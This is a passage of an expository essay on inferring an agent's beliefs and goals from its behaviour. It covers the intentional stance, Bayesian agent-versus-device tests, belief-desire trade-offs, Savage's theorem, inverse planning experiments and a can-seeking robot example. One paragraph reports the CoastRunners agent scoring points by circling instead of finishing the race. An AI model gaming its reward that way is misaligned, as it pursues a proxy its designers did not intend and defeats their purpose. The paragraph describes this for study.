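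Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether simple feedback systems, such as thermostats, are agents. According to McGregor and colleagues, some count them as agents, including Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in their AI textbook. Others, such as the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, hold that a thermostat may behave in some ways like an agent without being one. McGregor and colleagues take no side, but they think a theory should explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent, even if it lacks something that true agents have.

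If usefulness decides whether a system has beliefs, the answer depends partly on what else the observer knows. Describing thermostats as mistaken gave McCarthy a list of things to check in his overheated house, but an engineer with the wiring diagram might gain nothing from it. Dennett requires reliable predictions of a large amount of behaviour, and a thermostat has very little behaviour to predict. The usefulness test does exclude the lectern and the belief in one's own exact behaviour, but it makes having beliefs a matter of degree.

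The length of a description depends less on who is observing. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's model of a single choice, a complete list of an agent's behaviour needs an entry for every set of worlds that the agent's information might leave open. That makes 1,023 entries for 10 worlds and more than a million for 20. If the agent meets their conditions and has four actions, the observer can replace the list with the maximin rule and 40 utilities for 10 worlds, or 80 for 20. Brafman and Tennenholtz noted that this shorter description could be used to store and transmit programs. Describing a world that punishes every departure from a list saves nothing, because the description contains the list.

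Still, when a description in terms of beliefs and goals is short, there may also be a short mechanical one. For example, "Turn the wheel ten degrees and keep driving" completely describes the circling robot's behaviour. The observer needs some way to compare the two kinds of description.

### Weighing agents against devices

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed such a comparison in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device directly by how its inputs lead to outputs, and an agent by what it optimises. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each kind of description is, given the system's behaviour:

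P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)].

Suppose a robot has four possible moves in each of ten situations, and an observer initially thinks it equally likely to be an agent or a device. A device is equally likely to follow any of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible lists of moves. An agent is equally likely to head for any of 25 squares on the floor, and its target square determines its move in every situation. If the robot's ten moves all fit one square and no other, their probability is 1/25 for an agent and 1/1,048,576 for a device, so the odds are about 42,000 to 1 that the robot is an agent. If its moves fit none of the squares, it must be a device.

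This comparison is informative, but its result depends on the list of goals. An observer could add the goals that McGregor and colleagues construct, one for each possible list of moves, and consider all the goals equally likely. The odds that the robot heading for a square is an agent would then fall to about 2 to 1, and the odds for a robot with any other list of moves would be roughly even.

She can repair the comparison by giving the added goals very little weight. If they share a thousandth of the probability she assigns to all goals, the odds for the robot that heads for a square return to about 42,000 to 1, while the odds for the others are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a device.

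McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, object that this method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and they question whether anyone can in principle tell the two apart this way. Their theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. But it doesn't show that all goals deserve equal weight, and an observer who knows that people build robots to fetch things has good reason to favour simple destinations. The test gives a definite answer once she has chosen her classes and weights, but observers who choose differently may reach different answers from the same evidence.

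### Limits on memory and on belief

McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality, the study of decisions under limited resources, may offer a way to tell better attributions from worse ones. A real machine has finite memory, so it may be fairer to compare its behaviour with what other machines of the same kind could do.

Limited memory can change which behaviour is uniquely optimal. In a well-known problem in decision theory, an absent-minded driver passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Only the second exit leads home. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. If he turns off with probability *q* at each exit, he gets home with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal behaviour for a driver without memory.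 McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem to show that their results about determinism and updating can fail when memory is limited.

But a limit on memory does not remove the trivial attributions. A behaviour that is better than every alternative in some imagined world is also better than any smaller group of them there, so the circling robot can still "believe" that it must circle. Comparing a system with fewer alternatives only makes it easier to describe as optimal, as with the driver, a random system that gains such a description. To exclude anything, the observer would also have to limit the imagined worlds, for example to those simple enough for a machine of that size to represent.

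Brafman and Tennenholtz's original model already limits which beliefs the observer may ascribe to the robot. The plausible worlds must come from the possible worlds, and the robot's actions have their actual effects in every possible world. Leaving the circle therefore doesn't make the can unreachable in any of them. If the observer also fixes the robot's goal as fetching the can quickly, she finds no beliefs she can ascribe to the circling robot.

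This reply restores the most content but also requires the most background information. The observer cannot ascribe a belief in anything she has left out of the possible worlds. Suppose engineers built the robot for rooms where the can might also be at a fourth position, D, and then put it in a room where cans never stand there. If it drives towards D, they would naturally say it believes the can may be at D. An observer whose model contains only A, B and C would find no belief that fits.

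When she finds none, more observation can show whether she was wrong about the robot's goal, provided she chooses a new goal to test before she looks. If she thinks the circling robot wants to complete laps, she can put a box in its way. A robot that wants to complete laps and can steer should go around the box and rejoin the circle, while one with a jammed wheel will probably keep pushing against it.

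## Whether behaviour fixes one set of beliefs

If the robot steers around the box and rejoins its circle, it may want to complete laps, or it may want a full battery and believe that driving in circles charges it. The observer could test this by charging the battery herself and seeing whether the robot stops. Other rival descriptions are harder to separate, and some imply the same choices in every situation a machine could face.

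### Trading a belief for a desire

In 1957, when many philosophers hoped to define belief by behaviour, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each pointed out that what people do depends on their beliefs and desires together. The commuter's umbrella shows that she expects rain only if she wants to stay dry. If she liked getting soaked, expecting rain would be a reason to leave it at home. A behavioural definition of her belief therefore has to mention what she wants. But wanting is also a mental state, and a behavioural definition of it has to mention what she believes.

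Stalnaker accepted this circle and defined belief and desire together. An observer can therefore change the desire she ascribes if she changes a belief to match. With the scores in the earlier route table, a maximin robot that wants to find the can quickly goes left if it believes the can is at A or B. A maximin robot that wants to delay finding the can as long as possible, which reverses the sign of every score, also goes left if it believes the can is at B or C, because its worst result is −15 on the left route, −20 on the middle one and −19 on the right. The observer who said "B or C" can therefore keep her ascription by giving the robot a different goal.

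A gentler change of goal makes the belief disappear altogether. Suppose finding the can at C is worth 100 to the robot by any route:

| Route | Can at A | Can at B | Can at C | Worst result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left | 19 | 15 | 100 | 15 |
| Middle | 13 | 20 | 100 | 13 |
| Right | 8 | 15 | 100 | 8 |

This robot goes left even if it treats all three positions as plausible. An observer who accepts these utilities has no reason to think that the robot disregards C, because it may not care how long it takes to get there. She could test this by letting the robot learn that the can is at C, since it would then have no reason to hurry. But if she adds 100 to each of the original scores at C, instead of making them all equal, the robot's behaviour no longer differs even in that test.

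Economists face a related difficulty when they infer preferences from choices. According to the theory of revealed preference, a shopper who buys pears when she could have had apples shows that she prefers pears. In "Revealed Preference, Belief, and Game Theory" (2000), the philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that choices show preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. The shopper might prefer apples but wrongly think that today's are rotten.

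Hausman wanted economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders had confused the fair demand that theories be testable with a demand that theories never mention unobservable mental states. His distinction helps the robot's observer, who can test a belief and a desire as a pair by predicting what the robot will do next, even if no observation tests either of them separately.

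If two attributions make the same predictions, an observer may not need to choose between them. McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength of their framework that several attributions can fit one system, because this reflects the choices an observer makes when applying the intentional stance. But this approach does not settle whether the robot thinks the can might be at C.

### Probabilities and stakes

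Degrees of belief carry more information than a set of plausible worlds, but they leave the observer with even more freedom. Take a robot that maximises expected utility and considers A and B equally likely. For some reason, everything matters twice as much to it if the can is at A. Its expected utility for the left route is

½ · (2 · 19) + ½ · 15 = 26.5,

and for the middle route it is 23. Another robot believes to a degree of two thirds that the can is at A, and the stakes are the same for it in both places. Its expected utility for the left route is

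⅔ · 19 + ⅓ · 15 ≈ 17.7,

and for the middle route it is about 15.3. The figures for this robot are two thirds of those for the robot with even odds. The same is true of any act that scores *x* if the can is at A and *y* if it is at B, because

⅔ · *x* + ⅓ · *y* = ⅔ · (½ · 2*x* + ½ · *y*).

The two robots therefore rank all possible acts in the same order, so watching them make more choices between these acts would never reveal which robot has which beliefs.

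There is nothing special about two thirds. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability the observer first ascribes to state *s*, and *u*(*s*, *x*) the utility of outcome *x* in that state. She can replace *p* with any other probabilities *q* that are above zero in the same states, as long as she replaces the utilities with

*v*(*s*, *x*) = *p*(*s*) · *u*(*s*, *x*) / *q*(*s*).

The product of probability and utility then stays the same in every state, so the expected utility of every act is unchanged. For example, she could say that the robot with even odds thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance of finding the can at A, but cares 198 times as much about what happens there as about what happens at B.

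Even a belief that something has zero probability can't be identified with certainty from behaviour. If a robot's choices never depend on what would happen at C, it may be sure that the can is not at C, or it may regard everything that could happen there as equally good.

### What Savage's theorem takes for granted

This argument is consistent with Savage's representation theorem, even though the theorem yields a single set of probabilities for anyone whose choices meet his conditions. Those probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, which his conditions don't guarantee. They require the agent to *rank* outcomes in the same order in every state, and the robot with doubled stakes does so, since it prefers shorter trips wherever the can is. An observer who applied Savage's method to this robot would conclude that it assigns a probability of two thirds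 to the can being at A, although we supposed that it considers A and B equally likely. She could not discover this error from the robot's choices.

In *State-dependent utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016, reprinted from 1990) trace the problem to the choice of what counts as a constant outcome, meaning one worth the same in every state. They point out that there are often several candidates, and each can lead to a different "unique" probability.

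For example, suppose that next month a pound will be worth either one dollar or two, and that a trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 in the first case and one that pays £1 in the second. For small sums, we can treat utility as proportional to money. If a pound is worth the same to her in both cases, she considers them equally likely. But in dollars, the tickets pay $1 and $2, so if a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must consider the first case twice as likely as the second. Both readings fit the same choices and rely on the same theorem.

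Savage had noticed something similar and attributed it to how people build a "small world", his term for a description of a decision that leaves out most of the detail. Schervish and colleagues argue that this is the same problem, in which two equivalent representations treat different acts as constant.

The economist Edi Karni studied preferences that depend on the state of the world in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1985). Economists care about such preferences in cases like health insurance. Someone who pays a high premium may think she is likely to fall ill, or she may expect to need money more if she does.

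Schervish and colleagues also proved a theorem, similar to one of Karni's, that shows how to find a unique utility without assuming that any prize has a constant value. It uses hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment, such as a coin toss, determines both the prize and the state of the world. For example, a coin toss might decide between a short trip with the can at A and a long trip with the can at B, and the agent would compare this mixture with another of the same kind. Since the coin supplies the probabilities, the observer can use these preferences to work out how much each outcome matters to the agent in each state, and can then infer the agent's beliefs from its ordinary choices.

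A person can at least answer questions about such acts. The can-seeking robot cannot choose where the can is, so its movements never show these preferences. The observer could place the can by tossing a coin, but she would have to know that the robot believed the coin's odds, and that belief is one of those she is trying to discover.

### When the agent may also reason badly

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent chooses. But people often choose badly by their own standards, and some of their mistakes are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn if she has to infer both an agent's rationality and its goals. They were interested in machines that try to help people by inferring what they want from their behaviour.

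Their observer knows the person's surroundings and her whole policy. She describes the person by a *reward function*, which gives a number for each action in each state, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations, and Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the effects of those limitations. A pair (*p*, *R*) of planner and reward fits a policy π if

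*p*(*R*) = π.

They proved that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. To prove this, they chose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. An observer who knows π already knows everything the person would do, so further observation can't help her. If she has no assumptions about the planner, then for any policy she adopts on the person's behalf, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

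Results like this usually depend on taking absurd possibilities as seriously as sensible ones, so the natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this does not help. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

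- a planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else
- a planner that seeks the smallest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

They argue that a realistic account of someone's goals and biases contains more information than her behaviour does, so it will be more complex than these. It also has a mirror image of almost the same complexity, in which her goals are reversed and her planner pursues the opposite of those goals. In the mirror image for the can-seeking robot, the robot wants to delay finding the can, believes the can is at A or B, and goes left because that route would be best if it wanted to find the can quickly.

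These claims about simplicity are less secure than the theorem about planners, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Still, choosing the shortest program probably would not solve the problem. Even if the shortest program for a person's behaviour consisted of a realistic planner and her true goals, an observer could relabel the whole program as a planner that ignores its reward, adding almost nothing to its length.

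Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation. They think people already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

### Settling the goal beforehand

Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer starts with the utilities and the decision criterion, so they never claimed that behaviour alone determines beliefs. Someone who knows that engineers built the robot to fetch cans quickly has good reason to reject the story about a robot that wants to delay. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, though it is hardly controversial for a machine built to do a particular task.

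An assumption about what an agent wants can still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which did not finish the course because it had learned to score highly by crashing round in circles. An observer who assumed that it wanted to win the race would have to ascribe some strange belief to it, perhaps that the finishing line was somewhere on its loop. If she knew that its training rewarded points, she could explain its behaviour without such a belief. The designers of a machine that learns may reward something other than what they want, and the machine may end up pursuing something different from both.

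Even with the goal and criterion settled, several sets of plausible worlds may fit the agent's behaviour. Under maximin, the observer can always merge these sets into a single larger one that also fits, and Brafman and Tennenholtz's most general belief assignment selects that merged set. In the ranking of worlds that they ascribe to an agent, this means putting as many worlds in first place as the behaviour allows.

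Under averaging, this can fail when the sets overlap. In the simplest case, the chosen act scores 1 less than its only rival in the first of three worlds, 1 more in the second and 1 less in the third. On average, the two acts tie across the first two worlds and across the last two, but the chosen act loses across all three. The observer then has two equally large sets of worlds that fit the choice, and this rule gives no reason to prefer either.

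The rule is also useful only after the observer has settled the utilities. If she looked for the most general beliefs before then, she would prefer the story in which a can at C is worth 100, because in it the robot treats all three positions as plausible. She could find such a story for any agent in Brafman and Tennenholtz's model of a single choice, because when utilities are free, any choice that can be explained by the agent disregarding some worlds can also be explained without it. The rule would then assign these agents no beliefs beyond what they know.

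Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) propose two criteria for choosing between models that fit an agent's behaviour, and they show conditions under which these lead to a unique choice. But since all the models being compared fit the behaviour, the reason for preferring one must come from something other than the behaviour.

### Giving the agent many goals

If a machine takes instructions, an observer can also give it different goals and see what it does with each. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use this approach to derive a model of the world from the agent's policy and a set of goals. By comparison, planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model.

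By a *world model* they mean an estimate of the probability that each action, in each state, will lead to each possible next state. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions, can see the complete state of the world, and never chooses at random.
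- The agent is competent. For every goal made up of at most *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The goals can include alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult and engineers are easy to find, a competent robot looks for an engineer, so its choice is evidence of how likely each option is to succeed.

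Richens and colleagues use such either-or goals to measure one probability at a time. Suppose that on a slippery floor, the command "forward" moves a robot one metre with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it was. The observer picks a number *k* and asks the robot either to turn left and then move forward *at most k* times in ten tries, or to turn right and then move forward *more than k* times in ten tries. The robot has to return to the same spot after each try, so it can affect the result only by choosing which way to turn at the start.

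When *k* is 0, turning right is almost certain to succeed, and when *k* is 10, turning left is. The observer raises *k* until the robot switches from turning right to turning left. When *k* is 6, the chance of success is about 0.65 for turning right and 0.35 for turning left. When *k* is 7, the chances are about 0.38 and 0.62. The best policy therefore switches at 7, and dividing 7 by the ten tries gives 0.7, the correct probability.

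A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much. Let X be the number of successful moves and *k*\* the point where the robot switches. The assumption of competence implies that P(X ≤ *k*\*) and P(X ≥ *k*\*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). If δ is 0, both are at least a half, so *k*\* is the median number of successes. If δ is larger, *k*\* can be further from the middle, but a standard inequality limits how far. The resulting bound on the error of the estimate *P̂* is

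|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where *P* is the true probability and *n* is the number of steps in the goal. Ten tries make a goal of 21 steps, because each try takes two steps and the initial turn takes one. For the slippery floor and a perfectly competent robot, the bound is then about 0.14. With a thousand tries it is about 0.014. A robot that has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success would need goals about ten times as long to give the same bound.

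The method requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state, even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy. To pursue such goals, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is. The method can also fail for rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small probability.

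In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. Even so, the recovered model's average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

The method recovers a lot from outward behaviour, but it recovers how the world actually works, while the observer of the can-seeking robot wanted to know what the robot believes. The method works because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the actual world. The theorem would not apply to an agent with badly mistaken beliefs about its own movements, because that agent would fail at some of the goals.

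Richens and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which the agent has to do well only by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same bound. If the robot believes that "forward" works nine times in ten, it will switch at 9, even though the true probability is 0.7. This variant assumes less than Savage does, because the agent doesn't have to rank all possible acts and can be an imperfect planner. But it still assumes that the agent has a model of the world.

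The trade-off between beliefs and stakes is weaker here. Suppose the robot knows the true probability is 0.7, but values success twice as much when it has turned left. It will then turn left once that option has a third of the chances, so in ten tries it switches at 6, and the observer's estimate is 0.6. With a thousand tries, her estimate would be about 0.69. A fixed bias like this can at most halve the robot's chance of success, so it counts as a δ of one half, and longer goals correct for it.

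Other desires are harder to correct for. If the value of success to the robot doubled with every forward move along the way, then however many tries it had, it would behave exactly like a robot with ordinary desires that puts the probability at about 0.82. The original theorem's assumption of competence rules this robot out, because it would take hopeless gambles on some long goals. The variant no longer requires competence in the actual world, so the observer has to assume that the robot wants what she told it to want and nothing else.

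*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The observer looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to take one option than the other. This works only if δ is below one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin every time would have at least half the best possible chance of success at these either-or goals, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. The bound is also somewhat looser, at about 0.020 on the slippery floor with a thousand tries and δ at 0.1, compared with 0.015 for an agent that never chooses at random.

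Cifuentes also extended the result to worlds that the agent can see only in part. That brings it closer to the case of the can-seeking robot, which cannot see where the can is. But the observer would still need a robot that accepts new goals. If engineers built the robot only to fetch cans, she will see the same kind of evidence every day and will have to get the robot's utilities from the engineers.

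## Inferring beliefs from imperfect choices

Even if the engineers supply the right utilities, the observer may find no belief to ascribe, because the agency hypothesis requires each of the robot's choices to be a best choice. Suppose a small fault in its program makes the robot reverse half a metre before it takes the left route. This adds a metre to every search, so no beliefs fit, just as none fitted the robot that first drove ten metres the wrong way. The theory makes no allowance for this mistake being smaller, but most people who watched the robot would still say that it thinks the can is at A or B.

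*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports the same conclusion with a formal result about inferring an agent's goals. It shows that an observer who assumes the agent is exactly optimal has no guarantee of inferring the right goals if the agent departs from optimality in any way. But an observer who assumes only that the agent tends to choose better actions can be wrong about it in many respects and still infer goals that recommend the right behaviour.

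### Choosing better actions more often

A planner works out what to do from its beliefs and a goal. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people understand one another by reversing this process. In *inverse planning*, the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the beliefs and goals that probably led to the agent's actions. The observer assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always.

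To make this exact, let U(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a*, given the agent's degrees of belief *b* and its goal *g*. The probability that the agent chooses *a* is

P(*a* | *b*, *g*) = exp(β · U(*a*)) / Σ exp(β · U(*a*′)),

where the sum covers every available action *a*′. The number β expresses how reliably the agent chooses well. If β is 0, it picks at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always picking the best action. When β is 1, an action is about 2.7 times as likely as one whose expected utility is a unit lower. Researchers call this rule *softmax*, and an agent that follows it *Boltzmann-rational*.

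Bayes' rule turns these probabilities round:

P(*b*, *g* | *a*) = P(*a* | *b*, *g*) · P(*b*, *g*) / Σ P(*a* | *b*′, *g*′) · P(*b*′, *g*′).

Here P(*b*, *g*) is the *prior*, the probability the observer assigned to this belief-goal pair before she saw the action. The sum covers all the pairs she considers.

Suppose the observer knows that the robot wants to find the can quickly, and considers two beliefs it might have. Under AB, it gives even odds to positions A and B. Under ABC, it gives equal odds to all three. With β at 1, the scores in the earlier route table lead to these probabilities:

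| Route | Expected utility, AB | Probability, AB | Expected utility, ABC | Probability, ABC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left | 17 | 0.62 | 14 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 16.5 | 0.38 | 15.3 | 0.65 |
| Right | 11.5 | 0.003 | 14 | 0.17 |

If the observer initially considers AB and ABC equally likely and then sees the robot take the left route, the probability of AB rises to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.17), or about 0.78. Under exact maximin or exact averaging, the same movement would have ruled out ABC. Her confidence now depends on β. She would assign AB a probability of only 0.55 at β = 0.1, and would be almost certain of it at β = 10. As with averaging, the sizes of the utilities also matter, not only their order.

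The faulty robot is no longer a problem if the observer adds "reverse half a metre, then go left" as a fourth option. This option's expected utility is one unit below the left route's under either belief. Seeing the robot take it raises AB to 0.76, nearly as much as seeing the robot go left without the mistake.

But softmax gives every action some probability, so the observer can no longer discover that no belief fits. A robot that circles forever would be improbable under all her hypotheses, and Bayes' rule would still favor the one that fits best. To conclude that the robot isn't acting on beliefs about the can at all, she has to include that possibility among her hypotheses, for example as one of the devices that Orseau and his co-authors compared with agents.

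The trade-off between beliefs and desires also remains. A robot that wants to *delay* finding the can would take the left route with probability 0.99 if it gave B and C even odds, so only the prior counts against this explanation. If the observer gives this robot a prior of 1 per cent and splits the rest evenly between AB and ABC, her posterior is about 2 per cent for the delaying robot and 76 per cent for AB.

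On a longer journey the agent sees things that change its beliefs, so the observer has to model its eyesight as well as its choices. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the calculation for one step as

P(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | P, B₀) · P(P | S) · P(B₀, D, S).

S is the actual situation, P is what the agent perceives of it, B₀ and B₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after perceiving it, D is its desires, and A is its action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". From left to right, the factors on the right-hand side represent the softmax rule, the agent's Bayesian updating, its line of sight, and the observer's prior. The updating factor plays the same role as admissible belief change in Brafman and Tennenholtz's work.

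### What people infer from a path

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. In one of their animations, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. The campus has two parking spots for food trucks, and he can see a Korean truck in the near one. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, where a Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, though no Mexican truck was there, and that he had expected to find one in the far spot.

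The first experiment varied the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was in the far spot. Across 73 scenarios, the model's answers correlated at 0.91 with people's average ratings of his desires and at 0.78 with their ratings of his beliefs. Baker and colleagues had left out five more scenarios because the student's behaviour in them was inconsistent with rational agency, so the figures do not measure how well the model handles plainly irrational paths.

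They also tested simpler models. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are had a correlation of 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A version in which he doesn't mind how far he walks did little better on beliefs, at 0.10. But a crude rule based only on which way he moved, with weights fitted to the ratings, reached 0.77 for beliefs, about as good as the full model. It did much worse on desires, at 0.62. The belief ratings by themselves are therefore weak evidence that people invert a model of planning.

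The second experiment was harder for the crude rule. Participants could not see the food carts and had to work out where they were from a customer's path. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, that A or B might be closed, and that he would search until he found the best open cart. In one case he looks north, goes to look west, and comes back to eat at the north cart. He probably saw B in the north, went west hoping for A, and found A closed. If he had found C in the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the east. Across 19 such paths, the full model's correlation with the average judgements of 176 people was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the crude rule.

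People also put their conclusions about others' beliefs into words. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) used inverse planning to give those words a meaning. Their participants watched a player move through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys might be in closed boxes. At several points, participants chose the gems the player was probably after and rated sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1".

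The model lists every combination of a goal and an arrangement of keys, and gives each a weight. After each move, it multiplies each combination's weight by the softmax probability of that move given that combination. A language model translates an English sentence about the player's beliefs into a logical formula, and the sentence's score is the share of the total weight on combinations in which the player believes the formula. For example, if the player needs a blue key but walks past box 1, the combinations with a blue key in box 1 lose most of their weight, so the score falls for the sentence "the player believes there is a blue key in box 1".

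In a test with 100 participants and 18 mazes, the model's scores correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings of the belief sentences. The correlation was only 0.04 for a version in which the player moves closer to the gem without planning to fetch keys.

The 0.92 depends on the choice of prior. The model fitted people's judgements better when every sentence started at 0.5 (0.92) than when every arrangement started with the same weight (0.86). Giving arrangements equal weight favours "a red key in box 1 or box 2" over "a red key in box 1" from the start, because the first is true in more arrangements, but people did not favour it in this way. Ying and colleagues suggest that people ascribe a belief only when they have evidence for it. Brafman and Tennenholtz's most general belief assignment is similar, since it ascribes only the beliefs that the behaviour requires.

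Ying and colleagues assumed that the player knows where all the keys are, so their model cannot represent a false belief. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* reports a follow-up in which the player can be unsure or mistaken. Some participants wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and 186 others rated a selection of them. In the new model, "believes" requires the player to give the statement a probability of at least 0.75, while "might" requires 0.20 and "must" requires 0.95. The researchers chose these thresholds to fit the ratings. The correlation between the model's output and the ratings was 0.76, and it fell to 0.10 when they restored the assumption that the player knows where the keys are.

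### Matching people and recovering beliefs

These experiments support the claim that people's judgements about others' beliefs resemble the results of inverse planning. They do not test whether inverse planning recovers the beliefs that actually guide an agent. Baker and colleagues drew the student's paths themselves, so there was no real student whose beliefs the model could get right or wrong. They also set β to match their participants' ratings rather than anyone's actual errors. They acknowledge that people may expect others to be rational when those others are not. If so, a model could match people's judgements perfectly by making the same mistakes.

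To test whether a method can infer an agent's beliefs, researchers need an agent whose beliefs they already know. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) treats an animal's apparent mistakes as the best actions under false assumptions about how the world works, and tries to infer those assumptions along with the animal's changing beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) applied this approach to a simulated agent and recovered the assumptions and rewards it had been given. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but the simulated agent always chose the best action under its assumptions, and an animal might not.

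In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations. All are open, but a pedestrian may believe that some are closed. The researchers trained a neural network on the pedestrians' paths and their actual beliefs and preferences. If a pedestrian stops going somewhere she used to visit often, that is one clue for the network that she thinks it is closed. Her tastes never change in the simulation, but a real person might stop going because she had grown tired of the place. Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would identify her belief.

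They used inverse planning as a benchmark for predicting destinations and expected it to score close to the best possible. Their pedestrians follow nearly shortest paths, so inverse planning's assumptions are almost exactly true of them.

Accurately inferring what a person believes or wants matters most when a machine will act on the result. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot see the structure they are building from different sides, and the robot has to infer which target the person has in mind. A language model predicts what she would do for each possible target, then compares the predictions with what she did, so the method infers a goal rather than a belief. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) estimates where a person believes objects are, so that it can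 tell her when one she needs is somewhere else. The warning helps only if the estimate matches what she believes, however reasonable it would seem to an onlooker. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, likewise judge an inferred belief by whether it predicts a language model's further choices.

### When the mistakes are not random

Under softmax, an agent calculates every expected utility correctly and errs only in choosing, and serious mistakes are rare. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, objects to theories of ascription that begin with a perfectly rational agent and then make allowances. Whether or not that objection holds in general, real agents often repeat the same mistake, which softmax describes badly.

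*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. She looks only a few steps ahead, sees the bottom reward, and goes there. An observer who assumes she chooses by a softmax rule concludes that the bottom reward must be worth nearly as much to her as the top one. An observer who already knew the rewards' values might instead ascribe a false belief to her, perhaps that the top reward was gone. In simulations, using the wrong model of a person's errors harmed the inference far more than the errors themselves did.

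One remedy is to estimate β from the person's behaviour. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that this helps, but that no value of β can always make up for a systematic bias such as short-sightedness.

An observer who doesn't know about a fault in the can-seeking robot can become confident that it holds a belief it doesn't hold. Suppose the robot gives equal odds to A, B and C (belief ABC), but the fault sends it left nine times in ten whatever it believes. The observer watches ten searches, each starting from the same beliefs, and sees nine left routes and one middle route. With β at 1 and equal priors, she calculates odds of about 58,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong belief, AB. Watching longer would make her more confident in it. Adjusting β would not correct the error, because a softmax robot with belief ABC takes the left and right routes equally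 often at any β.

She has to consider that the robot might have the fault, and then find a situation in which the fault would change its behavior. For instance, she could let the robot see the can at C before it sets off, so that it is certain where the can is. A softmax robot with β at 1 would then go left about once in 60,000 searches, while the faulty robot would still go left nine times in ten.

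## Whether language models act on the beliefs they report

Trying the robot in a new situation takes another search, and the robot cannot tell the observer what it believes. A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue whatever text a user gives it. Its makers have not set aside any part of it for beliefs, but it is easier to study than the robot because an observer can ask it both how likely a patient is to have diabetes and whether to diagnose the disease.

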